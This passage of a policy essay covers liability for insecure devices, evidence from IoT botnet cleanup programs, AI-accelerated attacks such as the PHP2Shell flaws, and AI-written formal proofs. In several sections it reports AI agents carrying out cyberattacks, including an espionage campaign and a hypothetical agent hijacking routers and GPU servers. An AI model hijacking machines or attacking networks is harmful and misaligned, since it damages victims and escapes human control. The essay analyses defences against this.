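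A much larger change followed a rule about payment cards. From October 1, 2015, the major American card networks assigned the cost of fraud with counterfeit cards to whichever of the store or the card issuer had not switched to chip technology. The Congressional Research Service (2015) cited a July estimate that only 25 percent of retailers would be ready on time. Visa later counted more than 3.5 million merchant locations that accepted chip cards, up from 392,000 when the switch began, according to PYMNTS. That was about three quarters of American storefronts. The trade publication Digital Transactions puts the cost of preparing for the rule at $10.5 billion, most of which merchants paid.

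Some stores would have switched anyway, and there is no comparison group to show how many. Still, the rule had advantages that liability for AI catastrophes would lack. Counterfeit fraud was common, so stores could expect to lose money soon. The networks could take the money back without going to court, which made q close to 100 percent. And every store knew which equipment would protect it. Even so, the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City reports that the rate of fraud in face-to-face payments rose on some types of card network after the switch.

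### Making manufacturers pay

A manufacturer can often fix a million routers with one update. If the manufacturer bore the same $2.50 of expected liability a year for each router, the total would be $2.5 million a year, enough to pay several engineers to write updates. The essay *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* recommends, as a rough rule, placing liability on whoever can prevent a problem most cheaply. It argues that consumers as a group will keep misusing a widely available product even if they are liable for the results.

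The European Union has chosen this approach for consumer losses. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) updates the rules on defective products, covers software, and applies to products put on the market from December 9, 2026. Anyone harmed by a defective product can claim, even if they never bought it. A manufacturer can't reduce its liability by blaming a hacker who contributed to the damage.

Normally, a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that a defect probably didn't exist when it sold the product. It loses this defense if the defect results from a lack of safety updates that it could have supplied. If researchers find a flaw in 2031 in a router from 2027, the manufacturer cannot avoid liability simply because the router was secure when sold.

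The directive does not specify how many years of updates a manufacturer owes, so a court would have to decide what safety people were entitled to expect, taking legal cybersecurity requirements into account. The Cyber Resilience Act's required support period would probably influence that decision. Claims generally expire ten years after the product goes on the market. Manufacturers can also avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the flaw with the knowledge available while the product was under their control. That defense may become harder to use as AI gets better at finding flaws.

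The directive covers a narrow range of losses:

- death and injury, including medically recognized psychological harm
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work
- destruction or corruption of data that people do not use for work

Suppose an agent floods a hospital's network with traffic from thousands of insecure routers. A patient injured because treatment stops could sue the routers' manufacturers, though it might be hard to prove that one company's defect caused the injury. The hospital could not use the directive to recover the cost of restoring its systems, because the directive compensates only individuals. It does not cover stolen money either. Much of the damage from cybercrime therefore falls outside the directive, although victims may have claims under other national laws.

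The directive does address one of the largest gaps in owner liability. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, victims can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's EU representative, and if there is neither, from the company that stores and ships the product. Shops and some online marketplaces can also become liable if they fail to identify a responsible company in the EU or their own supplier within a month. A store that sells TV boxes like Videostrong's would therefore have a reason to find out who made them. But the old rules still cover boxes and routers already on the market, so the directive's effect will grow only as people replace them.

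Full liability for manufacturers may not be ideal. In an economic model, Lam (2015) found that a vendor responsible for all damage would spend too little on deterring attacks and too much on limiting the damage afterwards. Combining a minimum security standard with partial liability worked better, and Lam suggests that consumers should have a reason to invest in security too. The EU has something close to this combination, with security requirements in one law and limited liability in another.

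Manufacturer liability would do less to secure GPU servers. If a company puts a program meant for closed networks on the public internet without a password, the manufacturer has a good defense, and most of the resulting losses would be commercial. The company can prevent that mistake at the lowest cost, so owner liability suits companies better than households.

### Moving companies instead of households

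Supporters of owner liability can reply that most households would never have to do the calculation. A few successful claims could lead insurers to change their terms, retailers to drop a suspicious brand, and internet providers to replace the routers they own. Each of these companies decides for thousands or millions of homes. The card networks' rule and the German hotspot services show that businesses respond when a legal or financial risk falls on them.

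Internet providers are the best example because they may count as owners themselves. Suppose a provider owns a million old routers, each with the same $2.50 a year of expected liability. Replacing them at $80 each would cost about $11.4 million a year over seven years, far more than the $2.5 million a year in liability. But remotely turning off an unsafe setting on all of them could easily be worthwhile. Victims would also be more likely to sue a provider than a family, because a provider is easier to find and has more money. If q rose to 1 percent, the expected liability would be $25 million a year, more than the cost of replacing every router.

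Providers could also avoid the liability by selling the routers to their customers, much as the German cafés passed their risk to someone else. A law could prevent this by holding providers responsible for any router they supply or manage.

Liability would do more to make owners secure their machines if claims started early. An insurer has little data for pricing a catastrophe that has never happened, and a retailer may not worry about a rule that no court has applied. If owners were also liable for ordinary cyberattacks, courts would soon have cases to decide, and insurers could base their prices on actual claims before any catastrophe occurred.

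## What hardening programs without liability have achieved

Internet providers and governments have tried to secure routers, cameras and other equipment without making owners liable. They have warned owners, cut off internet access until owners dealt with an infection, scanned a whole country's devices for weak passwords, and set security rules for new products. The results give a rough idea of e in the formula, the fraction of compromises that hardening prevents. They also suggest whether owners, manufacturers or internet providers are best placed to do the work.

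### How researchers count compromised machines

Researchers usually can't examine a device in someone's home, so they wait for it to contact them. Many use a darknet, here meaning a range of unused internet addresses. Ordinary devices have no reason to contact these addresses, but malware that tries addresses at random will eventually reach some of them. Researchers also set up honeypots, which are decoys that look like insecure devices.

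Most of the studies below track Mirai, malware that appeared in 2016 and takes over routers, cameras and video recorders, often by trying factory passwords. Its source code is public, so criminals have written many variants. Mirai is easy to recognize in a darknet because its connection attempts carry the address it is trying to reach where a random number would normally go.

Darknets and honeypots record IP addresses instead of devices, and the two counts can differ widely, as they did for Kimwolf. If each address lasts d days and researchers watch for T days, an infected device will appear at this many addresses on average:

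addresses per device = 1 + T/d

The formula adds 1 because researchers usually start and stop watching partway through an address's life. If addresses change daily, a device appears at eight addresses in a week, so 8,000 addresses would represent 1,000 devices. If addresses last 30 days, the same 8,000 would represent about 6,500 devices.

*How to Count Bots in Longitudinal Datasets of IP Addresses* (Böck, Levin and colleagues, 2023) presents a counting method based on this relationship, using measurements of how long each provider's addresses last. Over four weeks, its estimates for the Hajime and Mirai botnets were 52 and 69 percent more accurate than those of the best earlier methods. Many researchers instead limit their counts to a day or less, but even a daily count overstated the size of the Torpig botnet by 36.5 percent, and shorter counts miss devices that are switched off at the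 time.

Counts can also be too low. *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (2016), a study of a Dutch program, points out that several machines can share one address, so three infected cameras in one home may count as one. Some botnets give each device an identification number, which could make counts more accurate, but two devices in the Mozi botnet can have the same number, according to *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (2023). IoT stands for Internet of Things, meaning connected devices such as cameras and routers.

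Scans for insecure devices also usually can't detect those behind a home router, so they would miss many TV boxes like those in Kimwolf.

Reinfection can make a clean-up look more successful than it was. If a device stays infected for D hours and then clean for R hours until the next infection, it spends this share of its time infected:

infected share = D / (D + R)

Removing malware from a device achieves almost nothing if the weakness remains and attackers find it again within minutes. If malware stays on a device for 66 hours and returns 20 minutes after each removal, the device is infected 99.5 percent of the time. Removing it after 26 hours instead lowers that figure only to 98.7 percent. This is why US authorities, after cleaning routers in the KV botnet, warned that hackers could return to them.

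Some of the programs below measured infections, while others measured security practice, such as how many devices have weak passwords. Better practice doesn't guarantee fewer infections, because malware may never reach a device with a weak password and can enter one with a strong password through a software flaw.

### A trial of emails and quarantine

*Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán et al., 2019) provides the best evidence, from a randomized trial at a European internet provider with several million customers. The provider learned of infections from Shadowserver, a nonprofit that sends network operators daily lists of compromised machines. Between November 2017 and April 2018, the researchers randomly divided 123 customers with Mirai infections into three groups.

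The provider quarantined one group. These customers could reach only 41 approved domains, including ones for banking, webmail and antivirus tools. If they tried to visit any other site, they saw a notice explaining the infection and how to remove it. They could restore their own connection by filling in a form describing what they had done, unless the provider had quarantined them repeatedly. The second group received the same advice by email only, and the third received nothing for 14 days.

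| Treatment | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

The researchers counted customers as clean only if they saw no sign of infection for another 21 days.

Quarantine's 92 percent cleanup rate is less impressive given that 74 percent of customers who received no notice were also clean. Mirai usually exists only in a device's working memory, so unplugging the device removes it. Still, quarantine reduced the share of customers who remained infected from 26 to 8 percent, and it shortened infections. If new infections arrive at a steady rate, the number of infected devices at any moment is proportional to how long infections last, so cutting that time from 66 to 26 hours would leave an attacker with about 60 percent fewer devices.

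That estimate is rough because it uses medians instead of averages. The groups were also small. In the quarantined group, 3 customers remained infected, compared with 11 in the group that got no notice. Emails had no detectable effect.

The provider could quarantine only the customers it knew were infected. On a typical day, Shadowserver listed about a tenth of the infected addresses that the researchers' darknet detected. The number of infected addresses on the provider's network fell from about 150 a day to fewer than 80 by the end of the trial, but without a comparison, it is unclear how much of this was due to quarantine.

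The study's main puzzle was why reinfection was common in the laboratory but rare among customers. In the laboratory, the researchers infected seven devices, restarted them to remove the malware and put them back online. Six caught Mirai again, with average times ranging from 2 to 47 minutes depending on the device. The seventh, a camera, stayed clean for 48 hours because it blocked all logins for half an hour after each failed attempt. But of 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined before the trial, only 5 had another infection in the next five months.

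About 40 percent of quarantined customers said they had disconnected a device, which explains some of the difference. But most customers who received no notice also stayed clean, and the researchers found no satisfactory explanation for that.

Other malware may be harder to remove. Çetin and colleagues expect their high success rates to change once attackers find ways to make malware survive a restart. In a broader study of infected machines, Çetin, Altena and colleagues counted 1,736 quarantines of 1,208 customers between April and October 2017, so 528 of the quarantines were repeats.

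### What owners do after a warning

In *User compliance and remediation success after IoT malware notifications*, Rodríguez, Verstegen and colleagues (2021) studied customers' responses more closely in a later trial at a Dutch provider. They randomly assigned 177 customers to quarantine, email or no immediate notice, and then surveyed 95 of them by phone. Among those surveyed, 43 of the 50 who had received a notice got rid of the infection, compared with 23 of the 45 who had not. Most of the 50 had been in quarantine, so this result provides little evidence about the effect of email.

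The notice asked customers to find the infected device, change its password, restart it, reset the router and change the router's password. The provider couldn't tell them which device was infected. Only 24 percent followed all five steps, but 92 percent followed at least one. Some stopped using the device, and one took it to a recycling center. In the earlier trial, about a third of the quarantined customers had run an antivirus program on their PC, which does nothing for an infected camera, but they still eventually removed the infection about as often as everyone else.

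Owners can therefore fix a device without fully understanding the problem, as long as they have a reason to try. Half of the quarantined customers in the Dutch trial said they acted simply to get their internet connection back. Only 22 percent of all notified customers gave a reason that concerned other people. This fits the economic argument for liability, because owners mostly responded to costs that fell on themselves. But unlike liability, quarantine took effect immediately, and customers could end it by fixing the device.

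Quarantine is also expensive for the provider. About half of the quarantined customers in the earlier trial phoned the help desk. Some ran small businesses from home and said they could not work, and a few threatened to cancel their contracts. Çetin and colleagues think quarantine will be hard to expand because providers have little incentive to pay for it.

A warning that doesn't interrupt anything is easy to miss. Takashima (2026), in *IoT は増え続けるのに、なぜセキュリティは追いつかないのか*, reports a Japanese experiment in which participants looked through an inbox containing a security warning from their internet provider. Only 5 percent recognized the warning as relevant to them. About half of the others had noticed it, but 89 percent of those took it for spam or thought it was meant for someone else.

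Some owners look for help on their own. *Am I Infected?* (Sasaki, Inazawa and colleagues, 2025) describes the first 27 months of a free website that researchers in Japan opened in 2022 to check visitors' internet connections for infected and insecure devices. The site checked 114,747 users and found malware at the addresses of 171. The paper reports a success rate of 88 percent, but this covers only the 67 infected users who came back for another check, 59 of whom had improved. If everyone who didn't return was still infected, the rate would be 35 percent. On the same assumption, the rate for insecure devices would be 18 percent. The study had no comparison group, so it's also unclear how many users would have improved without the site.

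### Japan's national search for insecure devices

In February 2019, Japan began a program called NOTICE that looks for devices attackers could easily take over, not only ones that are already infected. Japan had to change the law first because NICT, the government research institute that tests the devices, does so by trying to log in to them. NICT scans the addresses of participating internet providers for devices that respond. If a device asks for a password, NICT tries about 600 common combinations of usernames and passwords. When one works, NICT tells the provider, which warns the customer.

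By December 2023, the NOTICE project covered 112 million addresses at 82 providers. Eto and Kasama report in *The Achievements of the NOTICE Project over the Past Five Years* that the number of devices with weak passwords on two common remote-login services fell by 32 percent, from 2,005 in December 2020 to 1,365 in December 2023.

The program may deserve little credit for that decline. There is no comparison group, and December 2020 was the peak, so almost any later month would show a decline. People also replace old equipment without being warned. If routers and cameras last seven years on average, 35 percent of them would disappear in three years anyway. But new insecure devices kept coming online, so owners must have fixed or removed more than the net decline of 640. In the program's first year, there were enough new ones that MIC, the Japanese communications ministry, saw no major change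 in the total.

There is no clear sign that infections fell. NOTICE sent providers an average of 162 malware alerts a day in early 2020. In April 2025, it detected up to 1,011 infected addresses a day. These figures aren't directly comparable, because one is an average and the other a maximum, and more providers may have been taking part by 2025.

Some of the program's results look much better when they are separated by who acted. Eto (2025), in *IoT 機器調査から見える技術基準適合機器のセキュリティ対応状況*, presented several cases:

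- **An internet provider for apartment buildings** blocked outside access to the settings page of a D-Link router built into the walls. The number of vulnerable routers that NOTICE could see dropped from 13,939 in May 2024 to 1,295 in June.
- **A Japanese router maker** released an update while NOTICE sent out warnings. The number of infected devices trying to spread malware fell from about 6,000 to 2,000 within weeks.
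- **Another internet provider** learned in March 2022 that more than 4,000 modems it had supplied had poor password settings. It had the manufacturer write an update and finished installing it by early May.
- **A company that installs flow meters** secured the equipment that NOTICE had found, and the number of meters with weak passwords fell to zero.
- **Users of a Japanese mobile router** received warnings about a vulnerability. The number of vulnerable routers fell from 616 to 407 between June and September 2024.

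NICT chose these cases for a presentation, so they may be unusually successful. The router maker's update and the warnings also came at the same time, so their effects can't be separated. But the drop in visible apartment routers was too sudden for normal replacement to explain. In one month, a single provider removed about 12,600 routers from view, nearly 20 times the net three-year decline in devices with weak passwords. The routers still had the flaw, but outsiders could no longer reach it.

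Most of these numbers leveled off after the first drop. In August, 1,291 apartment routers were still visible. Business customers respond quickly, but providers told NICT that household customers are hard to reach, often don't believe that their devices are insecure, and can't act unless they know which device to fix. Providers also can't usefully warn people about a device that has no fix.

Businesses may be slow to act without a warning, which matters for owner liability. In the business network of the provider that ran the quarantine trial, the median Mirai infection lasted 198 hours, three times as long as among household customers who got no notice. Çetin and colleagues suspect that businesses switch their devices off less often. If companies act once they know about a problem, a rule that makes them look for problems could achieve a lot.

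### Internet providers in 83 countries

Blocking access to a weakness doesn't always reduce infections. *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware?* (Noroozian, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2021) compared 342 internet providers in 83 countries using darknet data from January 2016 to May 2020. Some providers with similar numbers of customers differed a thousandfold in Mirai infections, which suggests that a provider's choices might make a large difference.

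More than three quarters of the providers, together with their customers, had reduced the number of connections that exposed Telnet and FTP, two services Mirai used to spread. The researchers expected this to lower infections but found no significant effect, probably because Mirai's variants had found other ways in. In the darknet data from the quarantine study, attacks on devices' web pages had overtaken attacks on Telnet by 2018.

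Providers that were better at removing other malware had fewer Mirai infections. When the researchers ranked providers by how much they had reduced infections with Windows malware and similar malware, the best quarter had Mirai infection rates 29 percent lower than the worst quarter. The difference was 48 percent when they ranked providers by reductions in other IoT malware. The researchers recommend that providers invest in finding and cleaning up infections generally instead of blocking particular routes of infection.

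This study is much larger than the quarantine trials, but it shows only a correlation. Providers that clean up malware may also have more careful customers or supply better routers. The data also can't separate a provider's efforts from its customers' efforts.

The Japanese filter is probably still worth copying because it blocked access to a specific flaw in thousands of identical apartment routers, which left an attacker no obvious alternative on the same device. Closing Telnet on a camera is less useful if an attacker can log in to its web page with the same factory password. However, Eto's figures count vulnerable devices and do not measure how many infections the filter prevented.

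### Security rules for new products

Japan also has the most informative evidence on product rules. Since 2019, routers, cameras and similar devices that connect directly to the internet have had to control access to their settings and accept software updates. They must also either come with a unique password or prompt the owner to change the default one.

Takashima reports that models released since the rule began made up less than 10 percent of the devices with weak passwords that NOTICE found in December 2025. If devices last seven years on average, about 58 percent of the devices in use that month would have been bought after the rule began. Newer models therefore seem much less likely to have weak passwords. Some of the difference is probably due to shops selling old models for years after the rule began, and manufacturers might have improved their passwords without the rule.

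The rule was not strict enough to keep weak passwords off all new devices. By January 2025, NOTICE had found weak passwords on 57 models released since 2020, at least 45 of them officially certified. Some let the owner put off changing the factory password by choosing "change later", and others accepted short, simple passwords. The communications ministry is now revising the rule.

Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (PSTI) Act, which took effect on April 29, 2024, bans shared or easily guessed factory passwords. It also requires manufacturers to say how to report a security flaw and how long they will provide updates. Fines can reach £10 million or 4 percent of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

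DSIT's *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), a government survey, covered 33 manufacturers shortly before the law took effect. Of these, 52 percent said all their products already met the password rule, but only 27 percent said the same of the rule on update periods. The researchers had identified 394 manufacturers, and some that declined to take part were worried about revealing non-compliance, so the true figures may have been lower. Advanced Television's *Huge non-compliant rates in connected devices* (2024) reports that 92 of 124 products tested by the company SafeShark failed the requirements around the time the law began. Neither source includes later figures.

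The only measurements from both before and after the British law concern whether manufacturers give researchers a way to report flaws. For *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT*, Panesar, Neve and colleagues (2026) checked the websites of manufacturers around the world and found that the share with a reporting policy rose from 24 percent in 2023 to 36 percent in 2024 and 41 percent in 2025. Some of the new policies mention the law by name.

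2023 is a misleading starting point for measuring the response to the law, because the share of manufacturers with a policy fell that year when the researchers added many manufacturers to their list. The share rose by about 4.4 percentage points a year from 2018 to 2022 and by about 4.5 a year from 2022 to 2025. The law may have had a larger effect than these rates suggest, since the added manufacturers lowered the share, and its effect may be strongest in Britain. In 2025, only three of 15 sampled retailers, all British, had a policy from every popular manufacturer they sold.

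A reporting policy gives researchers somewhere to send a warning, but to fix a vulnerable router, the manufacturer still has to write an update and the router has to install it.

California's SB-327 similarly requires a device with a login that works from outside the home network to have a unique password or make the owner choose a new one before first use, according to Crowell & Moring's *California Enacts First IoT Security Law in U.S*. Nobody appears to have published a before-and-after measurement of the law's effects.

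Shared factory passwords now seem uncommon in new products. *Am I Just Dumb?* (2026) cites a study that found manuals or other documentation for 170 household devices, of which 4.7 percent came with a default password, most often smart TVs. No comparable figure exists from before the laws, so their effect is unknown. Password rules also don't address the maintenance tool that let Kimwolf's operators control TV boxes without a password.

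### Who did the work

The table compares the programs by who had to act. "Practice" includes whether outsiders can reach a vulnerable device.

| Program | Who acted | Measured change | Outcome | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine, 2017–18 trial | Provider, then owners | 92% clean after 14 days, against 74% with no notice | Infections | Good: randomized, but small |
| Email, same trial | Owners | 77% clean, against 74% | Infections | Good: randomized, but too small to rule out a modest effect |
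| Notices in the Dutch trial, mostly quarantine | Provider, then owners | 86% clean, against 51% | Infections | Fairly good: randomized, but covers only those surveyed |
| Free website check | Owners | 59 of 171 known to have improved | Infections | Weak: volunteers, no comparison |
| NOTICE password warnings | Owners | Weak devices down 32% in three years | Practice | Weak: no comparison, starts at the peak |
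| NOTICE mobile router warnings | Owners | Vulnerable routers down 34% in three months | Practice | Weak: one selected case |
| Apartment router filter | Provider | Visible vulnerable routers down 91% in a month | Practice | Fair: sudden change, but one selected case |
| Japanese router update | Maker, with warnings to owners | Infected devices down by about two thirds | Infections | Fair: two measures at once |
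| Closing Telnet and FTP | Providers and customers | No significant effect | Infections | Fair: 342 providers, not randomized |
| General malware clean-up | Providers and customers | Mirai rates 29–48% lower in the best quarter | Infections | Fair: correlation only |
| Japan's 2019 product rule | Makers | Newer models under 10% of weak devices | Practice | Fair: no direct comparison |
| Britain's PSTI Act | Makers | Reporting policies up from 24% to 41% in two years | Practice | Weak: similar to the earlier trend |

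Action by manufacturers and internet providers usually achieved more than appeals to owners. The largest declines came when one company changed thousands of identical devices or blocked access to them, much as a few dozen proxy companies cut off Kimwolf's main route into homes. But the results for closing Telnet and FTP show that a provider's involvement doesn't guarantee success. No one has compared a provider's action with an appeal to owners for the same device.

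Quarantine relied on both owners and providers. Owners did the cleaning, but only after the provider had detected the infection, told them about it in a way they couldn't miss, and made ignoring it inconvenient. Buterin's rule would give owners a reason to act without providing the other things that made quarantine work. A household would still not know that its camera was infected, and it would face the consequences of doing nothing only after a catastrophe, rather than right away.

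A legislator could combine the two by making households liable only if they ignored a warning from their internet provider. Owners would know what they had to do, and a court could easily check whether they had received the warning. The rule wouldn't cover infections that the provider didn't detect, and the provider in the quarantine trial didn't detect most of them on any given day. If customers blamed providers for the liability, providers would also have a reason to send as few warnings as possible.

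Making providers responsible for the routers they supply would avoid that problem, and providers could more easily justify the cost of quarantine if an infection could cost them money. Japan's experience suggests that many businesses would act quickly once they knew about a weakness, which strengthens the case for owner liability for equipment that companies run themselves, such as GPU servers.

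## Whether secured machines stay secure against AI attackers

A company that puts a login in front of its GPU server, or a family that resets its camera, removes only known weaknesses. The software probably still contains undiscovered flaws, any of which could let an intruder back in. Hardening therefore delays an AI agent and makes break-ins harder, but it doesn't keep the agent out permanently. The length of the delay depends on how quickly people find, fix and exploit new flaws, and AI is speeding up all three.

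### From flaw to fix

After somebody finds a serious flaw, the software's maker has to write a fix and the owner has to install it. Meanwhile, attackers may learn to use the flaw. The machine is vulnerable for this long:

exposed time = date the owner installs the fix − date attackers can first use the flaw

If the owner installs a fix before attackers can use the flaw, the machine is never exposed to that flaw. Suppose instead that attackers can use a flaw in a company's server from March 1, the maker releases a fix on March 3, and the company installs it on March 6. The server is exposed for five days. Automatic updates could have cut this to two days.

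The family whose router lost support in 2024 will get no fix for a new flaw. If attackers learn to use one at the end of 2026 and the family keeps the router until the end of 2030, the router is exposed for four years. The family can shorten this time only by replacing the router, disconnecting it or blocking access to the flaw.

New flaws keep appearing, so exposure also depends on their number. If n usable flaws appear at random each year and each one exposes a server for w days, the server has at least one open flaw for this share of the year:

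exposed share = 1 − e^(−n × w/365)

An unsupported router gets no patches, so its flaws stay open. The chance that it has at least one usable flaw after t years is 1 − e^(−n × t), where n is the average number of new usable flaws per year. The table uses invented rates to show how that chance would change if AI tripled n.

| Machine | Original rate | Three times as many flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Server, 3 days exposed per flaw | 5% of the year (6 flaws a year) | 14% (18 a year) |
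| Server, 1 day exposed per flaw | 2% of the year (6 a year) | 5% (18 a year) |
| Router, 4 years after support ended | 74% chance of an open flaw (1 every 3 years) | 98% (1 a year) |

The company can offset the increase by closing each flaw in one day instead of three, but the family has no equivalent option. A patient agent needs only one open flaw to hijack a machine, though an open flaw doesn't mean that anyone has hijacked it.

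### Faster and cheaper attacks

Researchers have begun to study "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents", meaning AI systems that could attack well-defended networks for weeks or months without human help. Such an agent would have to break in, avoid detection and maintain its own infrastructure. In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign, probably backed by the Chinese state, in which AI agents did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work against about 30 targets and people did the rest.

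If AI cyber capabilities keep doubling about every eight months, fully autonomous systems could arrive between 2028 and 2030. They may arrive sooner. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models have solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, even though the institute had not planted a flaw for them to find. In response, the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organizations on December 1 to expose less equipment to the internet and install fixes within hours.

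Criminals already use simpler AI systems in attacks. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, 2026). The attackers use software that security professionals developed to test clients' defenses, and run it on cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Some attacks caused downtime, and others gave the attackers a foothold for later activity (Faisal, *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, 2026).

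The agency also found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more thorough than a person's, but exploited no new weaknesses. They were also noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's conclusion that good security practice can prevent "nearly everything" it has seen. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026), which draws on the security company's work for more than 625,000 customers, likewise finds only limited evidence of entirely new kinds of attack.

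These findings support ordinary hardening, but the NCSC can describe only attacks that somebody noticed, so it may be missing quieter ones. Owners also often fail to stop attacks they could prevent, as Japan's warnings about weak passwords showed. A forgotten weakness used to be fairly safe because few people had time to look for it, but the NCSC warns that AI can now find in minutes what might once have gone unnoticed for years.

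Hardening still matters when attacks become cheaper, because it multiplies whatever an attempt costs:

cost per hijacked machine = cost per attempt / chance of success

Suppose an attempt costs $1 and works one time in ten, so the agent spends an average of $10 for each machine it hijacks. If hardening lowers the chance of success to one in a hundred, that cost rises to $100. If AI then makes attempts ten times cheaper, the cost falls to $10 with hardening and $1 without it. A more capable model could also raise the chance of success, and the strongest model in Palisade's tests broke into its easy target nearly every time.

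### The race to fix PHP

AI also helps defenders find flaws first. In October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by about 70 percent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws known as PHP2Shell. Either flaw could let a stranger run code on a web server without logging in. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the flaws had been in PHP for more than a decade.

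A PHP developer had noticed signs of one of the flaws in 2024, but nobody knew a practical way to exploit it. Each possible fix had a drawback, such as breaking other software, and the security team tried to decide by consensus. Work stalled and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls the delay "a structural failure" and blames the team's decision process and lack of resources.

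The security firm Calif began an AI-assisted audit of PHP on July 30, 2026, as part of an OpenAI program. Within 12 days, it had proved that a serious attack was possible. OpenAI reported the same underlying problem on the same day. If two teams using AI could find it independently, attackers with similar tools probably could too.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the critical reports |
|---|---|---|
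| August 11 | Calif and OpenAI report the problem | 0 |
| October 17 | Amazon records an attempt to exploit it | 67 |
| October 20 | The flaws' identification numbers leak online | 70 |
| October 21 | PHP releases the fixes | 71 |
| October 23 | Another critical PHP flaw becomes public | 73 |
| By November 19 | PHP fixes seven more critical flaws | 100 |

Calif found a working attack in less than two weeks, but fixing the problem took ten. AI had made the search much faster, while people still had to choose a fix that wouldn't break a large share of the web and sort through many useless reports. Since July 1, the PHP security team had published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. In *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, Daubois (2026) explains that a person reads every report before the team, a small group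 of volunteers and contractors, reaches a verdict.

The developers released the fixes less than 23 hours after the leak, and owners then had to install them. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes server operators spending the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had installed. An owner can also limit access to a site before a fix exists, but this makes the site less useful.

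Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that mass attempts to exploit the flaws began shortly after the release. On October 30, Whittaker wrote that defenders had largely averted a wave of mass hacks, but by November 19, Slashdot's *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (2026) called the flaws "widely exploited". Both could be right if most attempts failed, or if more succeeded in November. Neither source gives the number of servers that attackers took over.

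Many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. The October release fixed only versions 8.2 to 8.5, so owners of older versions had to upgrade or get a fix from someone else. A server running an older version is much like an unsupported router, except that a newer version of PHP is free.

Even owners who installed the October fixes at once had to patch again in November. The flaw that became public on October 23 went unfixed for about four weeks, according to *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026). One of the seven November fixes completed an October fix that had not fully worked (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

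In October, a careful owner could have been attacked four days before any fix existed. Strict liability would make that owner pay, while a negligence rule probably wouldn't. A law requiring owners to install critical fixes within a set number of days would reward them for acting promptly once a fix exists, which they can control.

### Machine-checked proofs for 123 libraries

Finding flaws one at a time doesn't show how many remain. Formal verification is an alternative in which someone writes a specification, a precise statement of what a program must or must not do, and a mathematical proof that the program satisfies it. A computer then checks every step of the proof. This used to take far too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years.

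In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem had Claude write such proofs for 123 open-source libraries, which are pieces of code that other programs reuse (Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*). The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by feeding programs enormous numbers of varied inputs. The work had three main steps:

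1. The researchers automatically turned each library's existing tests into specifications.
2. Claude wrote a proof that the compiled test program could not crash with a memory error on any input up to 64 MB.
3. A program called Rocq checked the proof.

The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. That is more than a person would want to write, but Rocq checks the proofs, so nobody has to read them. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

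The results are strong within their limits. An ordinary test shows that a program survived the inputs somebody tried, while these proofs cover every input up to the size limit. Memory errors are also among the most dangerous flaws, since they can let an attacker run code. But the proofs leave out:

- parts of a library that the test programs don't use
- programs that run several threads, or tasks, at once
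- versions compiled for chips other than RISC-V, which few ordinary PCs and servers use
- mistakes that don't cause a memory error, such as showing one customer another's files
- passwords, settings and hardware

The last item matters most for GPU servers. Even a proof that Ray's code was free of bugs would not have protected the hijacked clusters, because their owners had left them open without a password.

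A proof also shows only that a program meets its specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hardest part becomes deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make. Both work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells formal verification, but their point doesn't depend on who does the verification. If a specification requires only that a login page never crashes, a page that accepts every password can meet it.

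### Buterin's case for the defender

In *A shallow dive into formal verification*, Buterin (2026) explains in more detail why he expects cybersecurity to favor defenders eventually. He regards AI's ability to find flaws as a severe but temporary problem, after which defenders will be better off than they were before AI. He disagrees with people who argue that a defender will have to spend more on AI than the attacker does, or that developers will have to keep their code secret.

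Buterin starts from the idea, shared by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, that a program contains a limited number of flaws. If developers can find and fix nearly all of them, attackers will have little left to use. Memory-safe programming languages, better testing and software designs that isolate risky components have been making programs safer for decades. Buterin expects AI-assisted formal verification to speed this up.

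Buterin thinks proofs work best when the goal is much simpler than the code. With encryption, for example, people can state fairly briefly who should be able to read a message, even if the program that protects it is very complicated. Proofs can also cover a whole system, including the connections between components, where people often miss mistakes. For the rest of the software, he favors a small verified core surrounded by less trusted parts with limited powers, as EtherWorld's *Vitalik Buterin Predicts AI-Secured Blockchain Future* describes.

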